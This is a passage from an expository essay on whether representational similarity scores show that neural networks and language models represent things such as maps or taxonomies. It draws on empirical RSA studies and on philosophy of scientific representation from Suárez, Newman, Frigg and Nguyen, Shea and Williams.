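A network may also use two properties equally well but represent one far more strongly. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks on strings of 32 binary digits to answer two unrelated questions. The easy one was whether a particular digit was 1, and the hard one was whether four other digits had an odd sum. The networks learned to answer both perfectly on new strings. Yet in the layer just before the output, the answer to the easy question explained more than 50% of the variance and the answer to the hard one about 5%, according to a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), *Representation biases*.

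Both features split the inputs about evenly, so those percentages mean that a difference in the easy feature adds about ten times as much to the squared distance between two inputs as a difference in the hard one. The model matrix therefore shows two clusters, and anyone looking at it would conclude that the network had learned only one feature. But the network also uses the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues pushed the vectors along the hard feature's direction, they could flip the answers to the hard question without affecting the easy one, and a smaller push was enough.

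Part of the imbalance arises because the network learns the easy feature first, and that feature's share keeps growing long after the network has mastered it. Training on the hard feature first narrows the gap without closing it. The rest arises because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. To detect that exactly one of two digits is 1, it can check for "either but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods produce different patterns in the middle layers, so the variance spreads over more directions. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its input digits, the gap disappeared.

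Common features also took up more space than rare ones. In transformers, the design behind today's language models, features that the model had to output earlier took up more space than later ones. But one family of image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, although it learned colour first, and a training technique called dropout sometimes reversed the usual preference. Because of these exceptions, researchers can't apply a standard correction.

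These imbalances bias RSA results in a predictable way. A network trained on both questions looked very similar to one trained only on the easy question and very different from one trained only on the hard question. Some networks trained on hard tasks even looked more like networks trained on easy tasks than like others trained on the same hard tasks. Using cosine instead of Euclidean distance gave similar results.

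The same thing could easily happen in a correspondence test. A language model might have learned both where animals live and how they are related, and be able to answer questions about either. If habitat is easier to learn, or more common in text, it will mostly determine the distances between the model's representations of animals, and the model will score badly against a taxonomy it has learned.

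Lampinen and colleagues give homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, as an extreme case. The decrypted answer is correct, but the machine's internal patterns bear no visible relation to the numbers they encode. Nobody expects a trained network to work like this, but the example shows that the distances between a system's internal patterns don't always reveal what the system computes.

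### Matching geometry from different features

The opposite error, inferring shared processing from shared distances, has a longer history. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) starts with two systems that compare points on a plane. One uses the straight-line distance between points, and the other uses the angle between them as seen from the origin. If the stimuli form two clusters around (1, 8) and (8, 1), the clusters are far apart in both distance and angle, and the two systems' similarity matrices are highly correlated. If the clusters are instead around (1, 1) and (8, 8), they are still 9.9 units apart but lie in the same direction from the origin, so the correlation drops even though neither system has changed.

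Dujmović and colleagues then built a version with real photographs. They trained VGG-16, an image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They also trained copies of the network on the same photographs with one added pixel, whose position indicated the category. These copies learned to use only the pixel. They classified photographs with the pixel perfectly but did no better than chance on photographs without it, whereas the ordinary network did equally well on both.

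For one group of networks, a search program adjusted the ten pixel positions until the distances between them correlated at more than 0.90 with the distances between the ten categories in the ordinary network. For the others, the positions had no correlation with those distances or a negative one. The researchers used RSA to compare each pixel-reading network with the ordinary network at the last convolutional layer. On marked photographs, the networks with matching positions scored about as high as two ordinary networks compared with each other, and the other pixel-reading networks scored much lower. On unmarked photographs, all the pixel-reading networks scored much lower.

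Two more experiments replaced the ordinary network with a brain:

| Compared with | Categories | Placement of the marker | RSA score on marked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 10 | Fitted to the network's category distances | Near the ceiling |
| Macaque visual cortex | 8 | Fitted to the macaques' category distances | No detectable difference from a network trained on photographs (p = 0.38) |
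| Human visual cortex | 6 | By hand, following a hierarchy | No detectable difference from a network trained on photographs (p = 0.65) |

Failing to detect a difference doesn't prove the scores were equal. But a supplement to the experiments, *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, reports that in comparisons of individual images instead of category averages, the marker-reading networks scored higher against the macaques than the ordinary networks did.

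The experiment with human brain scans matters most for correspondence tests, because the researchers didn't fit the markers to any brain data. They put markers for living things near one another and away from those for lifeless things, and markers for faces closer together than those for bodies. This arrangement was enough to produce a match with the brain scans, and random positions scored significantly lower. Any feature that follows the same hierarchy could produce the same match, whether colour, texture or the position of a dot. Testing these networks against a taxonomy would presumably also give a high score to a network that has learned nothing about animals.

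The supplement connects this to Fodor and Lepore's objection to comparing minds by positions in a space. They imagined one person who represents dogs as small in size and medium in speed, and another who represents them as small in usefulness and medium in furriness. Dogs have the same position in both spaces, but the two people represent different things about them. The pixel-reading network is an actual example of this. Someone who holds that representations get their meaning only from their relations to one another could reply that the two people do represent dogs alike. Dujmović and colleagues answer that anyone who replies this way still has to explain why the relations match for some images and not for others.

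The researchers planted these confounds themselves, so their results don't show that confounds explain published scores. They argue that similar ones are likely because natural categories are hierarchical, and a later workshop paper, *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, makes the same argument about the image collections in current use. Finding the confounds among millions of pixel combinations is hard, and nobody has a statistical method that removes unknown ones. Dujmović and colleagues still consider RSA useful when the reference matrix comes from an explicit hypothesis, as in a correspondence test, but most risky when it comes from another complex system such as a brain.

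An explicit hypothesis helps only if the stimuli distinguish it from competing hypotheses. A set of dogs, cows, trout and sharks can't distinguish ancestry from habitat, because all the mammals live on land and all the fish in water. Adding whales and seals makes the tables for ancestry and habitat differ. Dujmović and colleagues recommend this kind of change, along with testing a wider range of stimuli and reporting that a score measures similarity of geometry rather than similarity in general.

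### When a match does guarantee something

None of this makes geometry irrelevant to function. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, worked out when one kind of similarity guarantees the other. Take two layers, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, and a task whose correct answer is *Y*. Their definition uses two quantities:

$$I(Z_1;Y\mid Z_2)\quad\text{and}\quad I(Z_2;Y\mid Z_1).$$

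The first is the information about the answer *Y* that $Z_1$ adds to $Z_2$, and the second is the information that $Z_2$ adds to $Z_1$. If both are zero, the layers contain the same information about the answer, and the paper calls them functionally similar for that task. The layers are representationally similar if both quantities are zero when the input replaces *Y*.

If every correct answer is a function of the input, two layers that contain the same information about the input also contain the same information about every answer. The reverse is not true, because two layers can both contain the answer to a task but discard different details that are irrelevant to it. Layers that agree on a detailed task must also agree on any coarser version of it, so layers that agree about dog breeds also agree about which pictures show dogs.

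Information that no later layer could extract is of little use, so Almudévar and Ortega restrict the definitions to *usable information*, which is what a chosen family of readouts can extract. The guarantee still holds if chaining two members of the family gives another member, and if members of the family can convert each layer into the other without loss. Similarity then depends on the family. If the family contains all linear maps, the stretched animal layer is equivalent to the original, since dividing one unit by ten recovers the original, but the two layers differ if the family contains only rotations and uniform resizing.

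RSA and linear CKA behave much like the stricter family. Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image networks. In the subset without convolutions, they rotated and resized one layer to fit another as closely as possible, and the quality of the fit accounted for 91% of the variation in RSA scores and 94% in CKA scores. They also joined the first part of one network to the last part of another through a small connecting layer, as Li and colleagues did with world models. As the fit between two layers approached perfection, the chance that the joined network kept more than 95% of its accuracy approached 1. Many networks joined at poorly fitting layers also kept their accuracy. Joins often worked in only one direction, so a researcher has to test both.

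This partly answers the worry about the pixel-reading networks. On marked photographs, their layers and the ordinary network's layer both contain the category, so a readout could get the right answer from either. The networks are functionally similar for those photographs and that task. They stop being similar when the pixel is removed, because the guarantee covers only inputs on which the layers are equivalent. The guarantee is also only about what a readout could extract. It doesn't show how the layer obtained the information or whether the network's own later layers extract it.

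In a correspondence test, a layer would meet the condition for this guarantee if its distances were exactly proportional to those on a map. Real scores are never that good, and the proof doesn't establish how much an imperfect score guarantees. The experiments suggest that the guarantee weakens gradually as the fit gets worse, but they covered only image networks trained on labels, and no transformers.

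### Geometry and mechanism

A good fit doesn't establish how a system works. The philosopher Bojana Grujičić argues in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024) that the same RSA evidence is compatible with several different accounts of how recognition works. She disputes the claim that image networks explain human vision because their matrices match those from brain scans.

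Grujičić argues that researchers who report a match in correlation distance, which ignores the overall level of activity, are assuming that later stages of processing don't rely on that level, while those who use Euclidean distance are assuming that they might. She points out that studies rarely check which assumption holds for the task.

The choice of distance measure can affect which theory the data support. Ramírez and colleagues scanned a face-sensitive region of the human brain while people looked at faces turned to five different angles. They compared two hypotheses from rival theories of how people recognise objects from different angles. In one, each cell prefers a single view. In the other, cells respond alike to mirror-image views, such as 45 degrees to the left and right. The data favoured the single-view hypothesis with correlation distance, but the two hypotheses fitted equally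 well with Euclidean distance.

Grujičić also argues that matching geometry does not show which properties of the stimulus a system tracks. Image networks that rely on texture, unlike people, who rely on shape, have matrices about as similar to those of human visual cortex as other networks do. If things with similar shapes also tend to have similar textures, a system that tracks shape and one that tracks texture will produce much the same distances between stimuli.

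She even denies that current image networks show how recognition might work, because their designers build in too few constraints from biology. That conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation in neuroscience, so RSA scores alone can't settle it. Her narrower argument is more convincing, and a modified form of it applies to correspondence tests. A map of France has no mechanism, so a researcher who compares a model with one isn't claiming that they share a mechanism. But the score still doesn't show which property of the items the layer responds to, or whether the distance measure counts the differences that later layers respond to.

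Grujičić proposes checking the distance measure by giving several networks unusual pictures, such as silhouettes and line drawings, and seeing whether networks with similar geometries make similar mistakes. If a measure rates two networks as nearly identical but they fail on different pictures, it probably isn't capturing what matters for recognition. She regards direct intervention on the activity as the stronger test. In a similar comparison in the benchmark by Klabunde and colleagues, the best measure depended on the kind of network.

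## Is a structural match enough to make something a representation?

A map of France represents France although it has no mechanism. So a layer whose distances match those between French cities might represent France too, even if nobody knows how the network uses them. Philosophers of science have long asked whether such a match is enough for representation in maps, equations and scale models. In *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation* (2004), Mauricio Suárez uses the example of an engineer's drawing of the Forth Rail Bridge in Scotland. We can ask how accurate the drawing is, and also what makes it a drawing of that bridge, however inaccurate it may be. A match score measures something like accuracy, but some philosophers have thought that the right kind of match also makes one thing a representation of another.

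They use "model" for anything scientists reason with in place of the thing being studied, which they call the *target*. A model in this sense can be a drawing or a set of equations, not only a neural network.

### Likenesses and mappings

The *similarity view* holds that a scientific model represents its target because the two are alike. Goodman pointed out that everything is like everything else in some respect, so Ronald Giere required the likeness to hold in specified respects and to specified degrees. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* quotes his example of two particles in Newtonian mechanics whose positions and velocities are very close to those of the Earth and the Moon. Michael Weisberg adapted Tversky's contrast model to score similarity. His score is the total weight of the features that the model and target share, divided by the total weight of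 the features that either has. If all features count equally, a scale model of a bay scores 6/10 when it shares six features with the real bay, has two that the bay lacks, and is missing two of the bay's.

On the *structuralist view*, a scientific model represents its target because a mapping between them preserves relations. Take Lille, Lyon and Marseille, with the relation "north of", and three pins on a wall, with the relation "higher than". Let *f* pair Lille with the top pin, Lyon with the middle one and Marseille with the bottom one. This is an *isomorphism*, because it pairs every city with a different pin, leaves no pin over, and for any two cities *a* and *b*

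$$a \text{ is north of } b \iff f(a) \text{ is higher than } f(b).$$

Scientific models rarely preserve everything, so structuralists have proposed looser mappings. A *partial isomorphism* allows some relations to remain unsettled. Suppose a survey has established that Lille is north of both Tours and Dijon, but not which of those two is farther north. A sketch that puts Lille above both and leaves their order open is partially isomorphic to the survey. Steven French and James Ladyman give the example of modelling a gas as a swarm of billiard balls. The motion of the balls stands for the motion of the molecules, their colour stands for nothing, and scientists may not yet know whether some of their other features stand for anything.

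A *homomorphism* can map several items to the same one, and it only has to preserve relations in one direction. If we colour the north of France dark and the south light, Lille becomes dark, and Lyon and Marseille become light. Whenever one city is at least as far north as another, its colour is at least as dark, so the colours never reverse the north-south order. The converse fails, because Marseille's colour is as dark as Lyon's although Marseille is farther south.

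A correspondence test checks for mappings of this kind. A Spearman score of 1 means that the pairing of items with activation vectors is an isomorphism for one relation among four items, "*a* and *b* are closer together than *c* and *d*". The layer that scored 0.83 against the railway put two of the fifteen pairs of distances in the wrong order, so it was not isomorphic to the railway. Calling the match partial doesn't fix this, because the layer does order those distances, and orders them wrongly. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) says that partial isomorphism can account for what a scientific model leaves out, but that it is unclear how it accounts for what the model distorts.

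### Suárez's five arguments

Suárez (2003), in *Scientific Representation*, argues against theories that reduce representation to similarity or isomorphism and treat scientists' purposes as inessential. Few philosophers have explicitly defended isomorphism in this bare form, but anyone who concludes from a high match score alone that a layer represents France relies on something very like it.

One argument against the similarity view is that scientists represent things by many means, including similarity, isomorphism and plain stipulation, so neither similarity nor isomorphism covers every case. The same seems to be true inside a network. Llama-3.1 represents weekdays in a circle, but it represents the time of day along a separate direction outside the circle. A defender of the similarity view can reply that similarity is broad enough to cover both the shape of a scale model and the geometry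 of a drawing. That may save the view, but a match score measures only one narrow kind of similarity, so a low score is weak evidence that a layer doesn't represent something.

Representation also has a direction. The drawing represents the bridge, but the bridge doesn't represent the drawing, and the drawing doesn't represent itself. It doesn't carry over from one thing to the next either. The bridge is an emblem of Edinburgh, but the drawing doesn't thereby represent Edinburgh. A match score, by contrast, is the same in both directions, and any matrix matches itself perfectly. Two networks that both match a map of France perfectly also match each other perfectly, although neither represents the other. Tversky's asymmetric similarities would supply a direction, but everything would still be similar to itself.

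Suárez's argument from misrepresentation is that a representation can be inaccurate, and that a user can also take it to be about the wrong thing, which he calls *mistargeting*. If a layer represents only what it is isomorphic to, an inaccurate layer represents nothing, and no network could misrepresent the position of Marseille. Setting a threshold doesn't solve this. If representation began at a score of 0.6, a layer with a score of 0.5 would not represent France at all, when we might want to say that it represents France badly. Mistargeting is possible because different things can share the same structure. For example, a pendulum has the same mathematical structure as a certain electric circuit, and a layer that arranged the months in a perfect circle would score as well against the twelve hours on a clock face as against the calendar.

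The similarity view handles inaccuracy better, because similarity comes in degrees. Newton's mechanics gets the planets' motions slightly wrong, but it is close enough for many purposes, and scientists can state how much error is acceptable. However, the acceptable error depends on the purpose, so this reply has to refer to users, whom the reductive theories left out. Match scores also depend on the purpose, since no general threshold separates good scores from bad ones.

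Suárez next argues that similarity isn't necessary for representation. The ink marks of an equation look nothing like a planet, and Picasso's *Guernica* represents atrocities of the Spanish Civil War although it most resembles a bull, a crying mother and a knife. Defenders of the similarity view answer that paintings aren't science, and that an equation specifies a mathematical structure, which can resemble the target even if the ink doesn't. Suárez also asks which similarities are relevant. If the answer is "those in which the one represents the other", the theory is circular. A correspondence test avoids this problem if the researcher specifies the relevant similarity in advance.

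Otávio Bueno and Steven French argue that the success of scientific models would be a miracle if the models had no similarity to their targets. Ghins similarly argues, in *The structural view of representation*, that a representation can't succeed without some transfer of structure from its target. It's plausible that success requires some shared structure, but it doesn't require a high match score. The networks of Lampinen and colleagues, for example, made full use of a feature that barely affected the distances between their internal representations.

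The last argument, that a match isn't enough to make something a representation, does the most damage to match scores. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and didn't intend to draw him, so its trail isn't a picture of him. Laptops of the same make are extremely similar, but none of them represents the others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives the example of an equation, written down at random, that happens to describe how water temperature affects the breeding of a fish in Colorado. Defenders of similarity mostly accept this argument and claim only that similarity is necessary. On that weaker view, a high score removes one obstacle to concluding that a layer represents France, but doesn't establish that it does.

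### Content and target

Bartels (2006), in *Defending the Structural Concept of Representation*, answers several of these arguments by separating what something could represent, which he calls its content, from what it does represent. In his account, homomorphism settles only the content. The actual target depends on a *representational mechanism*, which may be somebody's intention or a causal link. This mechanism gives the representation a direction, which the mapping lacks. It also allows for inaccurate representation, because it can pick a target that the mapping doesn't fit.

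The circle of months could represent the calendar or a clock face. If the mechanism that determines what the layer represents selects the calendar, the layer represents the calendar correctly. If it selects twelve stations along a straight railway, the layer misrepresents the railway, because the circle places the two ends of the line next to each other. Twelve chairs around a table fit the circle perfectly, but the layer doesn't represent them unless a mechanism selects them.

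Pero and Suárez, in *Varieties of Misrepresentation and Homomorphism*, object that the mechanism now picks the target whether or not the mapping fits, so the mapping isn't necessary. If someone mistakes the circle of months for a clock face, nothing in its structure reveals the mistake. Pero and Suárez also doubt that real scientific models meet the structural condition, because even the loosest homomorphism has to preserve every relation in the target, and nearly all scientific models ignore some. The billiard-ball model of gases, for example, leaves out free expansion. Billiard balls are also hard and shiny, while gas molecules are neither, and the model wrongly implies that a gas's viscosity depends on the size and shape of its container. Experiments show that viscosity depends only on density and temperature.

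Their objection seems right about the target, but Bartels's causal option could still be useful for networks. It would explain why the circle stands for months, because the word counts behind it come from people writing about the seasons, and clock faces had no part in producing them. The match score would then measure how well the layer represents the calendar. The causal option works less well for the map of Middle-earth that Louwerse and Benesh recovered, because Middle-earth doesn't exist and so can't cause anything.

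### Newman's objection

An older objection implies that a structural match may be trivial. In the 1920s, Bertrand Russell held that our knowledge of the physical world is purely structural, meaning that we know certain relations hold between things, and what pattern they form, but not what the relations are. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928, in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, that this leaves us knowing almost nothing. He relied on a theorem of logic, which Votsis quotes in *Is Structure Not Enough*. It states that for any collection of things with the right number of members, "a system of relations between its members can be found having any assigned structure".

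Any three states of a network can be matched to the north-to-south order of Lille, Lyon and Marseille. In logic, a two-place relation is just a set of ordered pairs. Three states form nine ordered pairs, counting each state paired with itself, so there are $2^9 = 512$ relations on them, whatever the states are. If we pair each state with a different city, in any way, we can define one of these relations, *R*, to hold from state *x* to state *y* exactly when the city paired with *x* is north of the city paired with *y*. The pairing is then an isomorphism because we defined *R* to make it one.

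There are six ways to pair the three states with the three cities. Each gives a different ordering of the states, and all six orderings are among the 512 possible relations on three states. So any three objects have some relation that orders them as the cities are ordered, and the claim that a network's states have one implies only that there are three of them.

The usual reply is to fix the relation before looking for a match. A correspondence test does this by using the distance between activation vectors. Suppose a layer has one unit, which produces 0 for *p*, 1 for *q* and 3 for *r*. The distances are then 1 between *p* and *q*, 2 between *q* and *r*, and 3 between *p* and *r*. We can compare them with the north–south gaps between the cities, which are about 2.5 degrees of latitude from Lyon to Marseille, 4.8 from Lille to Lyon and 7.3 from Lille to Marseille.

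| City paired with *p* | With *q* | With *r* | Order we can define on the states | Match with the fixed distances (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lille | Lyon | Marseille | *p*, *q*, *r* | 0.5 |
| Lille | Marseille | Lyon | *p*, *r*, *q* | −0.5 |
| Lyon | Lille | Marseille | *q*, *p*, *r* | −0.5 |
| Marseille | Lille | Lyon | *q*, *r*, *p* | −1 |
| Lyon | Marseille | Lille | *r*, *p*, *q* | 0.5 |
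| Marseille | Lyon | Lille | *r*, *q*, *p* | 1 |

If we can define any relation we like, as Newman's argument allows, all six pairings of the three cities with three vectors match perfectly, but only one does when the distances are fixed. The researcher can't choose the pairing either, because the vector for Lyon is whatever the layer produces for the input "Lyon". A perfect match is therefore a real finding, although with three cities it would happen by chance one time in six.

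*Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023) uses this reply to defend a comparison between language models and brain scans. It argues that Newman's objection applies only to the claim that some relation or other exists, and that its own comparison uses the same relation on both sides, a remedy Newman himself proposed. A correspondence test can't use the same relation on both sides, because a distance between activation vectors isn't a distance in kilometres. It can only fix both relations in advance and check whether they agree.

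The strength of the reply depends on whether researchers choose the relation beforehand. Twenty layers, three distance measures and three ways of choosing a token give 180 candidate relations. With three cities, some of the 180 would very probably match perfectly by accident. With ten cities there are 3.6 million pairings, so the chance that any of the 180 matches perfectly by accident is at most about 1 in 20,000. A large stimulus set therefore protects against Newman's objection even if the researcher has some freedom.

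But the relation we fix may not be the right one. In the animal network, stretching a unit changed the distances but not the output. The same problem arises for the target, which can have several structures depending on how we describe it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. French cities have one structure in kilometres and another in hours by train. A referee of the paper by Pero and Suárez argued, more strongly, that a gas isn't a structure at all, because nothing in it labels its elements or its relations. Somebody has to construct the reference matrix, and Newman's argument doesn't determine which one.

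### Inferences and keys

Suárez bases his own theory on what people do with representations. He states two necessary conditions and, like some philosophers writing about truth, looks for nothing deeper. First, a representation must have *representational force*, meaning that it leads a competent and informed user to think of the target. A spiral staircase can stand for a spring or for the structure of DNA, depending on how people use it. Second, a representation must allow such users to draw specific conclusions about the target. Suárez imagines two pens on a sheet of paper standing for two ships at sea. By moving the pens, we can work out that the ships' paths may cross and the ships may collide. If the paper stood for the ships and the pens for the sea, we could work out much less. A poor representation still counts as one, because the conclusions need not be true.

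The philosopher Gabriele Contessa objects that this account leaves unexplained how users reach their conclusions. Similarity can help, because a scientific model's likeness to its target is a good reason to trust conclusions that carry over from one to the other. A match score could serve the same purpose. Researchers can already work out roughly where places are from Llama-2's activation vectors, so the vectors represent places for those researchers, much as a column of mercury represents temperature for anyone who can read a thermometer.

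Roman Frigg and James Nguyen explain in more detail how users get from a scientific model to its target. Their account, called DEKI, has four conditions:

1. The scientific model *denotes* the target, meaning that it stands for it.
2. It *exemplifies* certain properties. A paint sample has a colour and draws attention to it, but it doesn't exemplify being rectangular.
3. A *key* translates these properties into properties that the target might have. On a map of the London Underground, the key links each colour to a line.
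4. The scientific model *imputes* at least one of the translated properties to the target, which may or may not have it.

Users must also interpret the object before it can exemplify anything useful. The Phillips–Newlyn machine, for example, models an economy with water flowing through pipes and tanks. It exemplifies economic properties only because its users treat the water flows as economic flows and have a rule for how much money a litre of water stands for.

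On this account, the probe for the four cities on the railway is a key that turns a vector into a position along the line. A researcher who uses it imputes a position of 680 km to city D, which is really at 700 km. RSA in effect tests a much simpler key, which translates distances in the layer directly into distances on the ground. A low RSA score shows that this key doesn't work, but another may, such as one that undoes the stretching of a unit.

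However, if researchers can choose any key, Newman's problem returns, so the key has to work for cities they didn't use to choose it.

### Who supplies the key for a trained network?

A mapmaker provides a key to what the symbols on a map stand for. In a trained network, an automatic procedure sets the weights, and nobody writes down what the numbers in the middle layers stand for. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, thinks people overlook this because they use "representation" in two senses. AI researchers and neuroscientists usually use it functionally, for patterns of activity that affect what a system does, while philosophers of science usually use it relationally, for something that stands in the right relation to a target. Networks trivially contain representations in the functional sense.

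Duede argues that networks also represent in the relational sense, because people interpret the first and last layers. For example, they take the input numbers to be heights in centimetres or weights in kilograms, and the output to be points per game. Readers of a language model's text do the same when they take "Lyon" to mean the city. But this doesn't show that anything in the layers between stands for a part of the target. In an ordinary linear regression, nearly every variable has a meaning in terms of the target. A *lattice gas automaton*, which simulates flowing liquids on a computer in time steps on a two-dimensional grid, reproduces the large-scale flow, but its grid doesn't correspond to anything in the liquid. Duede calls such scientific models *highly idealized* and places deep networks among them.

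He mainly argues against the idea that each layer must represent the world because it builds on the layer before. A photograph of a painting of an orchard is a photograph of the painting, and similarly, a layer computed from an earlier layer is at most a representation of that layer. The photograph may still preserve information about the orchard, but tiny changes to an input image can completely change a network's answer, which suggests that networks don't preserve information as reliably.

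Duede also discusses a network that predicts the energy needed to form a material. The researchers who built it found that an early layer grouped the chemical elements by their places in the periodic table, and concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of chemistry. Duede objects that nothing justifies this step unless we already assume that the layers represent chemistry. The researchers' comparison is very close to a correspondence test with the periodic table as the reference. The grouping is evidence that the layer matches the table, but the researchers supplied both the table and the interpretation.

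Duede's claim that nothing supports a detailed interpretation of the middle layers now looks too strong. Chen and colleagues' experiment shifting the vectors of cities suggests that the directions a probe finds can affect a network's behavior. But the experiment is mainly evidence about the functional sense of "representation", and we still don't know whether later layers decode positions from the vectors in the way the researcher's key does.

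*Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (Culcu, 2025) examines what researchers assume about where structure in networks comes from. It classifies papers by whether they treat the parts of a network as real things or only as positions in a pattern, and by whether they treat the structure as discovered or as imposed by design and training. Papers that treat it as discovered are further divided by whether they see it as an empirical pattern or a mathematical object. Words like "uncover" and "reveal" count towards discovery, and words like "construct" and "design" towards imposition.

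Culcu classified three of five papers as *structural idealism*, the view that people construct structures and impose them on experience, and none as *structural realism*, the view that structures exist in nature and science discovers them. This is weak evidence that researchers tend to see themselves as supplying the structure, because the sample is tiny and one person did all the coding. The papers also concern interpretability, scientific realism, reasoning and reinforcement learning, and none is a correspondence test. A correspondence test such as Gurnee and Tegmark's search for a map inside Llama-2 would surely have counted as discovery.

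Theories of scientific representation can leave the key to users because they are about tools that people use. Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen argue that a salt shaker can represent Madagascar if the people at the table say so, because those people's mental states already represent things and can give the shaker that ability. The hard question for them is how mental states represent anything, since no outside user supplies a key for those states. A network's middle layers are in a similar position when no researcher is looking at them. If they represent the world even then, something in the network must fill the user's role, and Williams proposes that exploitation does.

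## What must be added before a match counts as representation?

Exploitation is easiest to see in an animal, since nobody interprets a rat's brain on the rat's behalf. The rat hippocampus contains *place cells*, each of which fires most strongly when the animal is in one particular spot. Cells for neighbouring spots tend to excite one another, so the pattern of links among the cells corresponds to the distances among the places. The cells' positions in the brain don't correspond to those distances in the same way. Artiga notes in *Understanding Structural Representations* that two adjacent cells are hardly more likely to stand for nearby places than any other two.

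The correspondence would matter little if the rat didn't use it. Recordings show that before a rat runs along a track, the cells for places on the track can fire in the order the rat will pass them. The philosopher Nicholas Shea supposes that rats use such sequences to choose the shortest route. If the food is three places away by one path and five by another, picking the shorter sequence of cells also picks the shorter path. If an experimenter strengthened the link between two cells whose places lie on either side of a wall, the shortest sequence would lead into the wall. On this account, the rat succeeds because the links match the places.

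Shea, William Ramsey and Paweł Gładziejewski have all built theories of representation on cases like this. Newman's objection shows how easily structures can be made to match, so these philosophers also require the system to use the match. Ramsey and Gładziejewski also wanted to distinguish map-like representations from mere detectors, such as a cell in the eye that responds to light.

Artiga uses a test for exploitation that comes from Shea and from Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski. If strengthening the correspondence makes a system more likely to succeed at its task, and weakening it makes success less likely, that is evidence that the system exploits the correspondence. The earlier network that names a whale, a shark and a dog fails this test. If we multiply the shark's activity by ten, this time without adjusting any weights to compensate, the distances again agree perfectly with WordNet,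 but the network still names all three animals correctly. Improving the match doesn't affect the network's success, so the network doesn't exploit the match for this task.

### Gładziejewski's four conditions

Facchin (2023), in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, calls Gładziejewski's analysis the standard one and explains it with ordinary maps. An internal state represents a target structurally if it meets four conditions:

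1. *Structural similarity.* Parts of the state pair off one to one with parts of the target, and a relation among the first corresponds to a relation among the second. A map that showed some distances by the spacing of its dots and others by their colour would fail.
2. *Action guidance.* The similarity guides what the system does about the target, so a closer resemblance improves its chances. A map that puts Rome north of Paris makes travellers more likely to get lost.
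3. *Decouplability.* The state can guide action even when the target isn't affecting the system. A tourist in Buenos Aires can plan a trip with a map of Tokyo.
4. *Error detection.* The system can find out that the state is wrong, for example because following it keeps leading to failure.

A language model trained only on text seems to meet part of the decouplability condition automatically, because Lyon itself never acts on the model. Action guidance is harder to establish, since the model's only action is producing text. Error detection is also doubtful. During training, the model received a signal when it predicted the wrong word, which isn't the same as a signal that it had put a city in the wrong place.

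### Does anything in the model respond to the relation?

Williams adapts Shea's account to language models by asking two questions. The *causal sensitivity* question is whether later processing depends on the internal relation. The *success relevance* question is whether the model succeeds at its tasks because that relation corresponds to something in particular.

An example from Shea shows why causal sensitivity matters. Neurons might differ slightly in colour, and if they were paired in some way with objects in a person's surroundings, the colour differences might mirror a relation among those objects. But nothing in the brain responds to colour differences between neurons, so the differences don't represent that relation.

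Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found some evidence of causal sensitivity in language models. They gave models a question about the capital of France with its answer, followed by the same question about Poland. In certain layers, the model added a particular vector to its activation vector, without which it would have answered "Poland" instead of "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while the model was processing other prompts, it could change the output from "China" to "Beijing" and from "Somalia" to "Mogadishu".

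The intervention often failed to change the answer, but in many of these cases it still raised the *reciprocal rank* of the right city, which is one divided by the city's place in the model's list of likely next tokens. For example, a city that moves from tenth place to second goes from 0.1 to 0.5 without becoming the answer. The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, although it failed less often on other tasks, such as putting verbs into the past tense.

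Williams suggests, as a speculation, that the model might work out the step from "France" to "Paris" and apply the same step to "Poland". If so, the model would be sensitive to a relation between vectors, unlike a brain whose neurons happen to differ in colour. But this relation isn't the one that RSA measures. If each capital's vector is the country's vector $c$ plus a fixed step $v$, then for any two countries

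$$(c_i+v)-(c_j+v)=c_i-c_j,$$

so Warsaw is exactly as far from Paris as Poland is from France. This holds however the countries are arranged. We could place Poland next to Somalia, and the step would still lead to Warsaw as long as later layers recognised the vector it produced. The experiment therefore supports sensitivity to a shared direction, but gives no evidence that the model uses the distances between countries. Williams himself says that researchers have to answer the question separately for each relation.

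### Success at what?

Even a relation that affects processing may correspond to many things. Williams imagines that distances among states in a frog's brain happen to match distances among asteroids in a distant galaxy. The frog's behaviour may depend on the distances among its brain states, but the asteroids don't help explain why it catches flies. To rule out the asteroids as what those states represent, we have to know what the frog is supposed to achieve.

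This is a problem for models that handle only text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two islands, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and eventually answers in place of one of the islanders. It can reply sensibly about coconuts without ever having come across one. Bender and Koller argued that language models are like the octopus. If all of a model's tasks are about text, it may succeed by exploiting only a correspondence with text.

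The same answer can succeed at one task and fail at another. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, few people have heard the news, and nobody retrains the model. The answer "Warsaw" is now wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to predict what people are likely to write.

Williams decides which task a model has by looking at what shaped its behaviour, as Shea does for animals. Frogs snap at small black flying things, and evolution preserved the habit because those things were usually food. The frog's task is therefore to catch food, and it fails if it catches something inedible. In a language model, training plays the role of evolution. *Pre-training* adjusts the weights according to how well the model predicts the next token in existing text, so a false but common continuation counts as a good prediction. Many models then undergo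 *fine-tuning* with human feedback, in which people compare answers and a second network learns to predict their preferences. The raters may look for honest and helpful answers, so fine-tuning selects answers partly for what they mean and whether they are true. Williams concludes that a model with only pre-training has the task of predicting text, but that fine-tuning can give it the task of answering truthfully.

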